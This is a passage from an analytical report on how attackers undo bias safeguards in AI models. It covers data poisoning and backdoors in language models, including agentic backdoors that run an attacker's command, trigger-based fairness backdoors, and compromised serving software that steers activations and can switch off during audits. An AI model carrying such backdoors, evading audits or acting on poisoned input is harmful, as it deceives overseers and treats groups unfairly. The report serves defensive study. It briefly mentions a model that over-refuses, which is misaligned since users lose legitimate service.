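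The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as the training collection grows, so a larger collection no longer protects the model. It also gives the attacker more places to plant text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution of the poisoned text. Another likely reason for the stable number is that a rare trigger does not occur in clean text, so training on clean text has little effect on how the model responds to it.

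That second reason does not apply to the attacks on loan and bail data, which had no trigger. Genuine records of women who repaid contradict false records of women who defaulted, so the share of poisoned data still matters there. A lender therefore cannot use the figure of 250 to estimate how many false loan records would bias its model. The share also affects a language model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that predictions on clean text get worse as the poisoned share rises.

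Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining the model on clean text.

### Routes into the training data

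An attacker still has to get the documents into the collection. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that this was feasible. Someone who buys one of the web addresses that a dataset links to can change what later users download. According to a survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), they estimated that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images, would cost about 60 dollars. That share is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

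Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training collection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the attack on archived pages to avoid harming real sites, and estimated how much of the poison would reach the training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 72% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters. Together, these rates mean about 0.13% of pages could carry poison into the training data, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one widely used collection.

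At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated commenting. But the comments in their simulation averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data then removed much of it, and more of it from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

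### Backdoors that outlast clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for hidden triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents, systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the harmful command.

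The most successful trigger was an ordinary folder name that could appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, it worked on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

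Clean fine-tuning may have affected the preference for a company and the backdoor differently because it includes many ordinary questions but hardly ever the trigger, so it has more chances to correct a general preference. This is a conjecture, since the two teams used different models and training methods. The difference matters for bias because developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse racist requests. A discriminatory backdoor from pretraining might survive fine-tuning as the harmful command did, but Hu and colleagues did not test discrimination.

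Their results also limit what one can conclude from the figure of 250 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That percentage is rough because it comes from a single training run, but making a model run a specific command after several stages of clean training takes more poison than making it produce gibberish straight after pretraining.

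Attackers can also poison the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks aimed at particular tasks, attacks using ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. The models had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and size made no consistent difference. On tasks the attacks did not target, the unwanted behaviour appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on average.

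Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Their simplest experiment used a small program that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the program misread only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they carried the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without a patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

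This is because the program could at first predict the false labels from either the shape of the digits or the patch. The clean images ruled out the shape. The same thing happened in language models. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German, which was the planted behaviour. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the trigger, the name Michael, and to none of the others.

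Unrelated clean data did weaken the effect, so dilution sometimes helps. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a trial model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A lender that buys records from several brokers would be safer training the trial model on the suspicious files together with the rest.

### Fair until the trigger appears

A fairness backdoor makes a model treat groups unequally only when the trigger is present. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write the attacker's goal in two parts:

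$$\Phi(\theta, D) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(\theta, \tau(D)) \gg 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for a set of normal inputs and $\tau(D)$ for the same inputs with the trigger added. $\Phi$ is the difference in the model's accuracy between the two groups. The attacker wants this difference to be close to zero on normal inputs and large on triggered ones.

To achieve both, the attacker trains the model on three kinds of examples. Normal inputs keep their correct answers, which preserves accuracy and keeps the first gap small. Triggered inputs from the group the attacker wants to spare also keep their correct answers, while triggered inputs from the targeted group get the attacker's answer. The model has to learn to respond to the trigger only for the targeted group.

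Suppose a loan model approves 80% of creditworthy men and women, except that it approves only 20% of creditworthy women whose applications mention a new kitchen. The equal opportunity gap among applications that mention a new kitchen is 60 points. If one application in a hundred mentions one, the women's overall approval rate is 79.4%, and the gap across all applications is 0.6 points. A test set of 2,000 records is too small to distinguish that gap from chance. If no test record mentions a new kitchen, the gap is zero.

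Bias mitigation would not help either, because the gap on ordinary records is already small and leaves almost nothing to correct.

The attacker has to get the trigger into the application, which is difficult in practice. A woman applying for a loan has no reason to include a phrase that would get her refused. The trigger must either be something applicants already write, such as a mention of the kitchen, or be added by someone between the applicant and the model, such as a broker who fills in the forms.

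Content moderation suits the attack better. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024), an early test of the idea on language models, used a classifier that sorts online comments into toxic and harmless. The attacker wanted toxic comments about Jewish people to pass as harmless. Someone who posts such comments would benefit from the attack and so has a strong reason to include the trigger. The groups in this test are the people the comments are about, not the people who write them.

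The attacker could alter some of the training data but could not see or influence the model. Xue and colleagues compared their method with two older ones at a poisoning rate of 15%, with altered examples replacing genuine ones. The gaps are differences in accuracy between the groups, in percentage points.

| Attack on the comment classifier | Accuracy on normal comments | Gap on normal comments | Gap on triggered comments |
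|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 2.7 | not applicable |
| False labels for one group, no trigger | 71.2% | 75.8 | not applicable |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.2 | 45.5 |

Flipping the labels of one group created the largest gap, but a fairness test would reveal it, and accuracy fell by 18 points. The ordinary backdoor got almost every triggered comment past the classifier, whichever group it was about, so it did harm without treating the groups unequally. Only BadFair met both parts of the attacker's goal. It made the classifier pass 91% of triggered comments about the targeted group as harmless, compared with 22% of those about other groups.

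Xue and colleagues repeated the test on two more datasets and with three language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The gap was between 1 and 4 points on normal inputs and between 43 and 79 points on triggered ones. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 1.2 points on average. The largest gaps came from a dataset of news articles, where the attack made the model classify stories about Asia as sport. This result shows that the method works but has little to do with discrimination. The gaps on triggered inputs were between 43 and 56 points for toxic comments and tweets about women.

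These experiments attacked ordinary classifiers whose gaps were small from the start, so they do not show an attack undoing a bias correction.

### Whether the gap survives an update

Organisations often download a published model and train it further on their own data. This may not remove a backdoor, so a hospital or lender can't rely on updating its models for protection. Luo and Shu studied an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacker builds and publishes the model, which gives it more power than a broker or the attacker in BadFair. While building the backdoor, the attacker simulates the kinds of updates that users are likely to make and adjusts the backdoor until it survives them.

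The main test used photographs of skin conditions, with sex as the protected attribute. The trigger combined a faint pattern over the whole image with words added to the question. It was meant to make the model diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, in women who did not have it. The researchers then trained the model twice more on clean images of other parts of the body, using three different methods.

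| Attack | Gap on triggered images at release | After two rounds of clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu's attack | 49 points | 28 to 33 points |
| BadFair | 56 points | 6 to 7 points |
| TrojFair, an older attack on image classifiers | 64 points | 9 to 10 points |

Further training therefore removed most of the older backdoors, but an attacker who planned for it kept more than half of the original accuracy gap between men and women. The new backdoor also weakened somewhat. With the trigger present, accuracy for women rose from 11% at release to between 61% and 65%. The gap stayed wide partly because accuracy for men also rose, from 60% to about 93%.

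At release, the model also had a fairness gap of 8 points on normal images, which is more than the attacker would want. A hospital that tested it on arrival might have rejected it for that reason alone. After two rounds of training, that gap was 1.5 points or less. A test on chest X-rays gave smaller gaps, which fell from 23 points to about 14. In that test, the published model classified only 35% of normal images correctly, so few hospitals would adopt it.

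The results also varied widely between models. In the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), the gap on skin images grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after the updates. In another, it peaked at 16.5 points. When the researchers used the backdoor on skin images from a different group of patients, the largest gap they reported was about 12 points.

Developers commonly mix old examples into new training so that a model does not forget earlier skills, but this precaution may strengthen a backdoor. With this method, the gap on skin images reached 71 points. Luo and Shu reason that a method that helps a model keep what it has learned will also help it keep a backdoor. However, in the same comparison the gap for the other three methods was 58 to 69 points, about twice as high as in the main test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

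To use this backdoor, the attacker must alter both the image and the question when the model is in use. This requires access to the hospital's software or help from someone who submits the images, and conventional controls on the inference pipeline could prevent the tampering.

### Dialect as a trigger

This obstacle disappears when people supply the trigger themselves, for example by writing in a particular dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned language models on ordinary instructions mixed with poisoned examples, each of which paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with an answer based on a racist stereotype. They tested whether the models would then treat other prompts in the dialect the same way.

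The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% (four of about 4,000 examples) to 5% (200 examples). Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the answers against a list of ten stereotypes. At the 5% rate, it flagged stereotypes in 72% of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to prompts in the dialect.

That figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not give one for the same model before poisoning. The results for two other models suggest that the judge found many stereotypes regardless of the amount of poison. It flagged 34% of one model's answers with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200. For the other model, it flagged 36% in both cases. Either four examples had nearly the full effect, or the judge would have flagged about a third of the answers without any poisoning.

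The researchers also scored toxicity with a program, and this time they reported scores for unpoisoned models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score for prompts in the dialect rose from 5.3 without poison to 35.1 at the 5% poisoning rate, while the score for the same prompts in standard English rose from 0.8 to 4.5. This is better evidence that the poison affected the dialect in particular. But the scores did not rise steadily with the poisoning rate. When the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 15,000 clean ones instead of 4,000, the larger model's score was only 2.4, while a 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples explains this pattern, which also does not support the researchers' conclusion that larger models are more susceptible.

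This attack is easier to find than BadFair, because a tester who includes prompts in the dialect will trigger it. But a fairness test written entirely in standard English would miss most of it.

### Losing the safeguards against bias

Abbas and colleagues noticed another effect that comes closer to undoing bias mitigation. The original models refused prompts that asked for racist content. After the poisoned fine-tuning, they complied, often at the first attempt, and used slurs that did not appear in the poisoned examples. The models must have learned those words in pretraining, and the poison apparently weakened the later safety training that had kept the models from using them.

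The poison may not be the only cause of the damage. Abbas and colleagues cite Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can remove a model's safeguards. Separating the two causes would require fine-tuning the same model on clean data alone and giving it the same racist prompts. Abbas and colleagues describe their clean models as the ones from before fine-tuning, so their comparison does not show how much of the damage came from the poison. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data should repeat the tests for bias afterwards, since the original developer's results may no longer hold.

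Refusing racist prompts is also just one part of treating people equally, since a model could refuse them all and still write weaker job references for women. A direct test would start with a language model whose developer had measurably reduced such a gap, then check whether poisoned fine-tuning brought it back. Chang and colleagues ran this kind of test on small classifiers, but none of the language model experiments described here did.

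Many developers also train their models on preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. An attacker who works as a rater can mark the worse one. Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues, whose work Abbas and colleagues summarise, flipped some of these choices and taught a model to give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. Long answers are harmless in themselves, but the result shows that raters can plant a hidden behaviour. The experiment did not test whether raters could reverse a bias correction in this way.

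### Attitudes towards topics and the cost of removal

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model. They use "bias" to mean an attitude towards a topic, not unequal treatment of groups. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and the AI company OpenAI. The attacker is the company that builds the model, and can poison up to all of its fine-tuning data. Some backdoors responded to particular words and others to the topic itself, which users would bring up on their own.

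Another language model scored how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The answers averaged 0.13 before the attack. The strongest method, which fine-tuned the attacked model on answers written by a more capable model, raised the average to as much as 0.48. Attempts to make the answers more positive had little effect, and the lowest score for any method was 0.10. Das and colleagues argue that the original answers were already positive, which left little room for improvement. They add that the model assigned a lower probability to the positive training texts than to the negative ones, which made the positive texts harder to learn.

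If this also holds for groups of people, an attacker could more easily make a model disparage one group than praise another. That remains to be tested, and it would not apply to loan decisions, where the model either approves or refuses.

The backdoored models kept most of their general ability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the original model got 46% right and most of the backdoored ones came within 5 points of that. Someone choosing a model by its test scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

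Das and colleagues then tried two methods of removing the backdoors without knowing the trigger. The first, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more consistently from layer to layer. It reduced the bias only partly, and the strongest negative backdoors remained largely in place. It also lowered the MMLU scores substantially, perhaps because the backdoor training had changed some of the parameters the model needs for other tasks.

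The second method, CleanGen, runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that word with the trusted model's choice. It removed more of the bias and did little harm to the test scores, but it requires two models in memory at once, which roughly doubles the computation. In these tests, the trusted model was the suspect model before the attack. A company that had such a model could often just use it, and would need CleanGen only if the suspect model could do something the trusted one couldn't.

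Where the attacker had tried to make answers about a topic more positive, CROW overcorrected in some models, leaving them more negative about it than they had been originally. A developer who runs such a method as a precaution would need to measure the model's bias again afterwards, because the method may have introduced a new bias.

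## Experiments that change decisions after training

Poisoned data has to get through collection, training and testing before it does harm. An attacker who can access a deployed system skips all three stages and may need to change only one number.

### Two cut-offs become one

Suppose a lender has corrected its decisions by post-processing, so that it approves people in the larger of two groups from a score of 620 and people in the smaller group from 580. It approves 640 of the 800 qualified people in the larger group and 160 of the 200 in the smaller group. Both rates are 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. Then someone resets the lower cut-off to 620. The lender still approves 640 qualified people in the larger group but only 110, or 55%, in the smaller one.

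The gap is now 25 points, but the lender's overall figures barely change. It approves 75% of the 1,000 qualified applicants instead of 80%. Losses from bad loans may even shrink, because the people it now turns away had some of the lowest scores. The model file is unchanged, so its hash still matches, and repeating the original tests on the model's scores will give the original results.

Change control would catch the edit if it covered the settings file and the second person knew why the cut-offs differed. A request to use the same cut-off for everyone sounds like a step towards equal treatment, so a colleague who did not know about the correction might well approve it.

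### Small changes to the input

Applicants cannot edit the cut-off, but they can change what they put on the form. Researchers usually find the most effective changes by following the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input value. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, give the standard procedure as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

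Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each input value, and the attacker raises or lowers the value according to the sign of that entry. The size of the step is $\alpha$. After each step, $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved further from the original than the attacker allows. To calculate the gradient, the attacker needs either the model's parameters or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

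A simple loan model, for example, multiplies an applicant's debt by −2 and years in the current job by +1, both on a standardised scale, and approves anyone whose total is above zero. An attacker who wants creditworthy people refused, and who can change each value by at most 0.1, raises the debt by 0.1 and cuts the years by 0.1. Every total falls by 0.3, so the decision changes only for the approved applicants whose totals were 0.3 or less.

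Suppose the model approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 80 of 100 creditworthy women, but 10 of the approved men and 30 of the approved women have totals that low. The attack leaves 70 men and 50 women approved, widening the gap from zero to 20 percentage points. An ordinary fairness test would not reveal this danger beforehand, because it counts decisions without measuring how narrow each one was.

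Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, called this weakness robustness bias. They drew two classifiers that both label every point correctly. With the first, a small change can flip 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% in the other. With the second, the same change can flip 30% in each. For any group $P$, they measured the share of people whom the model classifies correctly and who are further than a distance $\tau$ from the decision boundary:

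$$\hat{I}_P(\tau) = \frac{\left|\{x \in P : d(x) > \tau \text{ and the prediction is correct}\}\right|}{|P|}$$

The distance $d(x)$ is easy to calculate for a simple model but not for a neural network. The researchers therefore estimated it by attacking each image until the prediction changed and measuring the size of the alteration to the image. In models that guessed a person's age group from a photograph, images of people labelled Black were less robust than others in every network they tested, while images of people labelled Asian were more robust. Images of other groups were more robust in some networks and less robust in others, so both the data and the trained model affect robustness.

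The estimates are rough. Two attack methods agreed on whether a subgroup was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 comparisons, but most of those subgroups were object categories rather than groups of people. A third method, which calculates how far an input can move without changing the model's decision, matched the exact answer for a simple model only two-thirds of the time. Nanda and colleagues also point out that guessing age from a face is a flawed task, which they used only to show that the problem exists.

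### Attacks aimed at the gap

An attack on accuracy widens the gap only if one group happens to be closer to the boundary. Chai and Wang instead replaced the loss in the formula with a measure of unfairness, the difference between the groups' average scores:

$$L = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }1} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }0} f(x_i)\right|$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's score for person $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups. Following this gradient raises every score in the group that already does better and lowers every score in the other. Some of these changes correct mistakes. For example, a creditworthy man whom the model wrongly refused may now get his loan, and a woman who would have defaulted may now be refused.

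Accuracy can therefore fall less than one might expect. If a lender has 100 male applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 female applicants, of whom 40 would, a completely successful attack makes it approve every man and refuse every woman. Its decisions are still correct for 120 of the 200 applicants.

Chai and Wang demonstrated the attack on a model that predicts gender from the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset. The gap in true positive rates between younger and older people rose from 3 to 86 points, although the attack could not change any input value by more than 0.1. On CelebA and three other datasets, they compared an ordinary neural network with networks that used pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing to reduce bias. The gaps rose sharply for all four networks under attack, and the mitigation did not help. This is direct evidence that an attacker can undo each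 type of bias mitigation without changing the training data or the model. The later published version, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that a model can seem fair and still treat groups very differently after changes to its inputs that are too small to notice.

However, the attacker in these tests is unusually powerful. He knows the model's parameters and each person's group, and he can alter everyone's input to raise one group's scores and lower the other's. Women would not lower their own scores to help him, so he would have to control the software between the application form and the model, where conventional security controls have a good chance of stopping him. A broker who fills in forms could carry out a weaker version of the attack by adjusting only male clients' figures.

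### Fairness limits and robustness

Bias mitigation may also make a model easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple case with two equally large groups. Values in each group follow a bell curve, centred on $\mu_-$ with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and on $\mu_+$ with a larger standard deviation, $K$, in the second. The model uses a cut-off to separate the two groups, and it is fair if it errs equally often on both.

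Let the centres be −1 and 1, and let $K$ be 5. The most accurate cut-off is then about 0.79, and the model errs on 3.6% of the narrow group and 48% of the wide one. To equalise the error rates, the developer has to move the cut-off to

$$\theta_f = \mu_- + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{K+1}$$

which is −0.67. The model now errs on 37% of each group. The new cut-off runs through the crowded middle of the narrow group, so many more people are close to it. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.1 could turn 0.8% of all decisions from right to wrong at the accurate cut-off, and 2.3% at the fair one.

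Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with neural networks on images. The proof assumes that everyone in a group should get the same answer, which makes its setting quite different from lending. It also concerns equal error rates, and a developer who wanted equal approval rates might have to move the cut-off in the other direction.

Another way to combine fairness with robustness is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training examples and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. Their attacker tries only to cause errors and can change six numeric fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If ages had a standard deviation of 13 years, that would allow a change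 of about four years.

The researchers also trained models with a fairness budget, which limits the squared difference between the groups' average scores. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 points. The table gives their results for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

| Training | Parity gap without attack | Parity gap under attack | Balanced accuracy under attack | Men's lead in true positive rate under attack |
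|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0 points | 23.9 points | 64.1% | 14.0 points |
| Adversarial | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | 71.9% | 16.1 points |
| Adversarial, with a fairness budget | 9.1 points | 9.2 points | 67.3% | −2.7 points |

The attack widened the ordinary model's gap by about 5 points, even though the attacker was not targeting fairness. Adversarial training prevented most of that increase but barely changed the original gap. The fairness budget halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points. A small neural network gave similar results.

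The last column shows the risk of watching only one fairness measure. With the budget, high-earning women became slightly more likely than high-earning men to get the favourable prediction. At the tightest budget, the parity gap nearly vanished, but women's true positive rate was about 20 points higher than men's, and balanced accuracy had dropped to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the narrowing came from giving men fewer favourable predictions. At the middle budget without an attack, men's rate of favourable predictions fell by 8.4 points, while women's rose by 1 point.

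Rivas and Frank show that one model can have a smaller gap and resist attack better than an ordinarily trained model. They did not train a model with a fairness budget alone, so their results cannot confirm or refute the claim that fairness weakens robustness. They also ran only three training runs per setting, so the exact budget at which women overtake men remains uncertain.

Adversarial training can also protect some kinds of input much better than others. *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, an earlier study of image recognition, reported that an adversarially trained network still recognised 67% of cars under attack but only 17% of cats. The study compared types of object rather than protected groups, but a lender that trains for robustness would have reason to measure the result for each group separately.

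### A compromised serving component

Large models run inside serving software, which passes each question to the model and returns the answer. In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has compromised part of that software. The attacker cannot change the model's parameters or the user's question, but can read and alter the model's internal activations as it generates an answer.

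The experiments used diffusion language models. Most language models choose one word at a time and don't revisit it. A diffusion model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many passes, predicting each missing word again on every pass until it settles on one. The attacker can therefore see how likely the chosen answer has become and adjust how strongly to push the activations on the next pass.

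The main test used 400 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each question asks the model to choose between people from two groups without enough information, such as whom to hire when nobody's qualifications are known. The correct answer is always that one cannot tell. Each question appeared with its three answer options in three different orders, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The attacker wanted the model to choose the Black person.

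| Condition | Chose the targeted group | Chose the other group | Correctly chose neither | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Constant push of the same average strength | 22.2% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Push adjusted on every pass | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% |

The gap between the two groups rose from 1.8 to 16.7 points. A constant push had much less effect, because it was too weak for some questions and strong enough to ruin the output on others. On a second benchmark, SocialStigmaQA, the share of stigmatising answers rose from 17.6% to 58.1%, though 17.4% of outputs were invalid. The attack also shifted answers to SocialStigmaQA prompts that did not mention the stigma, so it seems to have controlled which option the model picked more than the model's bias against a group.

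The size of the effect varied. When the attacker targeted older people, the gap moved by 37 points. When the target was Asian or white people, over 90% of the outputs were invalid, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures. In the main test, the gap was 39.5 points when the targeted group was the first option and averaged 5.3 points when it was second or third, so testing only one order could have made the attack look severe or nearly harmless. In a second diffusion model, the gap grew by only 4 points, and in a third, a constant push worked slightly better than the adjusted one.

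An audit of the stored model would miss the bias, because the bias is not stored there. An auditor who copied the model file to a clean computer and asked the same 1,200 questions would measure the original gap of 1.8 points. The file's hash would match, and the recorded prompts would look normal. Hashmi and colleagues recommend testing the running service, where the attack visibly makes the model answer less often that it cannot tell and give more invalid answers. An attacker who recognised the test questions could still switch the attack off while the auditor was asking them.

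Ordinary security controls offer some protection here, because the attacker must first compromise the serving software, and integrity checks on that software could expose the change. In the experiment, the attacker knew from the benchmark's labels which group each option named. On a live service, the compromised component would have to work this out from each question.

Developers use the same technique, called activation steering, to reduce bias. When Hashmi and colleagues reversed their attack so that it pushed the model away from the targeted group, the gap fell from 1.8 points to 0.2, with 1.8% of outputs invalid. The original gap was too small for this to show that the method can correct a serious bias. But the result suggests that if a company relied on steering to keep its model fair, someone with access to the serving software could turn the correction off as easily as resetting a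 cut-off. The researchers did not test this, and the model they attacked had no separate bias correction to undo.

### An image filter that sorts faces

Attackers outside the company can usually only send inputs and read the answers. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Michele Cerreta and Gabriele Costa showed that this can be enough to give a model a task its owner never intended. They turned an image filter from the company FalconsAI into a classifier of demographic groups. The filter's intended task is to separate normal images from those unsuitable for work, such as sexual or violent ones.

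A program searched for a pattern of changes in colour, brightness and shape to apply to every photograph of a face. It tried many patterns, kept those that worked best, varied them and tried again. When a successful pattern was applied, the filter tended to label photographs of white people unsuitable and those of Black people normal, so the attacker could read the two labels as ethnic categories.

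Accuracy on test faces ranged from about 73% with the worst of three patterns to about 86% with the best. It was only 64% to 66% for gender and for whether a person was over 25, where guessing would give 50%. Blurring, shifting or compressing the altered photographs before they reached the filter reduced accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

The search could take up to 26 million queries. Cerreta and Costa ran a published copy of the filter on their own computer, and each search took about five hours. A live service would probably charge for so many requests, limit them or detect them. An attacker who already has thousands of labelled faces could also train a classifier directly, although using someone else's filter saves resources and may shift the blame.

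The attack exploits bias left in a model. The experiment did not undo any bias mitigation in the filter or change its decisions about other people's photographs. In 12 searches for ethnicity, the patterns always matched white faces with the unsuitable label, which may mean that the filter's training images were unbalanced. However, a successful pattern does not prove that a model is biased against a group. The same method also made a program that reads handwritten digits tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy, and that program had no demographic bias to exploit.

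### Prompts and supplied documents

Attackers can also target the text that helps control a language model's behaviour. The effect of such an attack is hard to measure because harmless changes in wording also affect the results. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, varied the instructions, the worked examples in the prompt and the requests to avoid bias. This changed which models ranked as the most biased. Researchers therefore need to know how much a bias score varies without an attack before they attribute a rise to one.

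A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions for every user's conversation. Anyone who can edit it is much like the employee who can reset a cut-off, and such edits have changed how live chatbots behave. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) tested hostile system prompts on four sets of scenarios about social bias. The Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models resisted better on average than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Larger models were not always more resistant, as the attacks worked better on the largest Qwen2.5 model than on the smaller ones. The small Llama 3.1 model refused to answer in 51% of cases under prompts aimed at a particular judgement. Refusing prevents a biased answer, but it would also make a service useless to many of its customers. These models are now old, and newer ones may react differently.

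Users can also try to draw out stereotypes through their own messages. The method in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) starts with a harmless scenario and adds a sentence that implies a stereotype without openly harmful words. The user then asks the model to state the assumption behind the sentence, and builds on the reply. A filter that looks for slurs or explicit insults would probably miss the first message. But the user is usually the only person who sees the answer, so this method does less harm than a changed system prompt.

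Documents can reach more people because many chatbots use retrieval, meaning they search a collection of documents before answering and copy relevant passages into the prompt. *Red-Teaming for Inducing Societal Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment close to an attack on retrieval. The researchers converted a dataset of harmful stereotypes into a network of 51,371 linked statements and presented it to language models as a superior source of knowledge. The models, including those trained for safety, gave more biased answers.

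That result suggests that text supplied at the time of use can weaken earlier safeguards against bias. But the researchers supplied the stereotypes themselves. To influence other people's answers, an attacker would have to get a document into the company's collection and make sure the system selected it for the right questions. The first step would be easy if the company lets customers or suppliers add documents.

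These prompt experiments examined model outputs about groups, not decisions about individual people. Predicting a person's income is closer to such a decision. According to Hashmi and colleagues, Mo and colleagues reported in *TrustLDM* (2026) that two diffusion language models showed gender disparities on this task, and that a malicious context made the disparities worse.

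## Incidents in deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. The edit changed the service for all users without changing the model itself. People who asked Grok about unrelated subjects on the social network X then got answers about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa.

### The change to Grok's prompt

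According to xAI, the edit instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change. In a statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

Conventional security controls covered the unauthorised modification that led Grok to talk about "white genocide", but they failed to stop it. A review rule stops an edit only if the software refuses unreviewed changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI promised afterwards to prevent employees from updating Grok without a review, which suggests that its software had allowed this before. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification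 for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where outsiders can check them for suspicious changes, provided that the published text is the text in use.

The only account of how the change happened comes from xAI, and the company did not disclose in its statement what happened to the employee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change was sabotage or a misguided attempt to follow someone's wishes. Grok's answers concerned race, but the chatbot was not making decisions about people, and the news reports contain no measurement of how it treated different groups.

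### Users who taught Tay and Gmail

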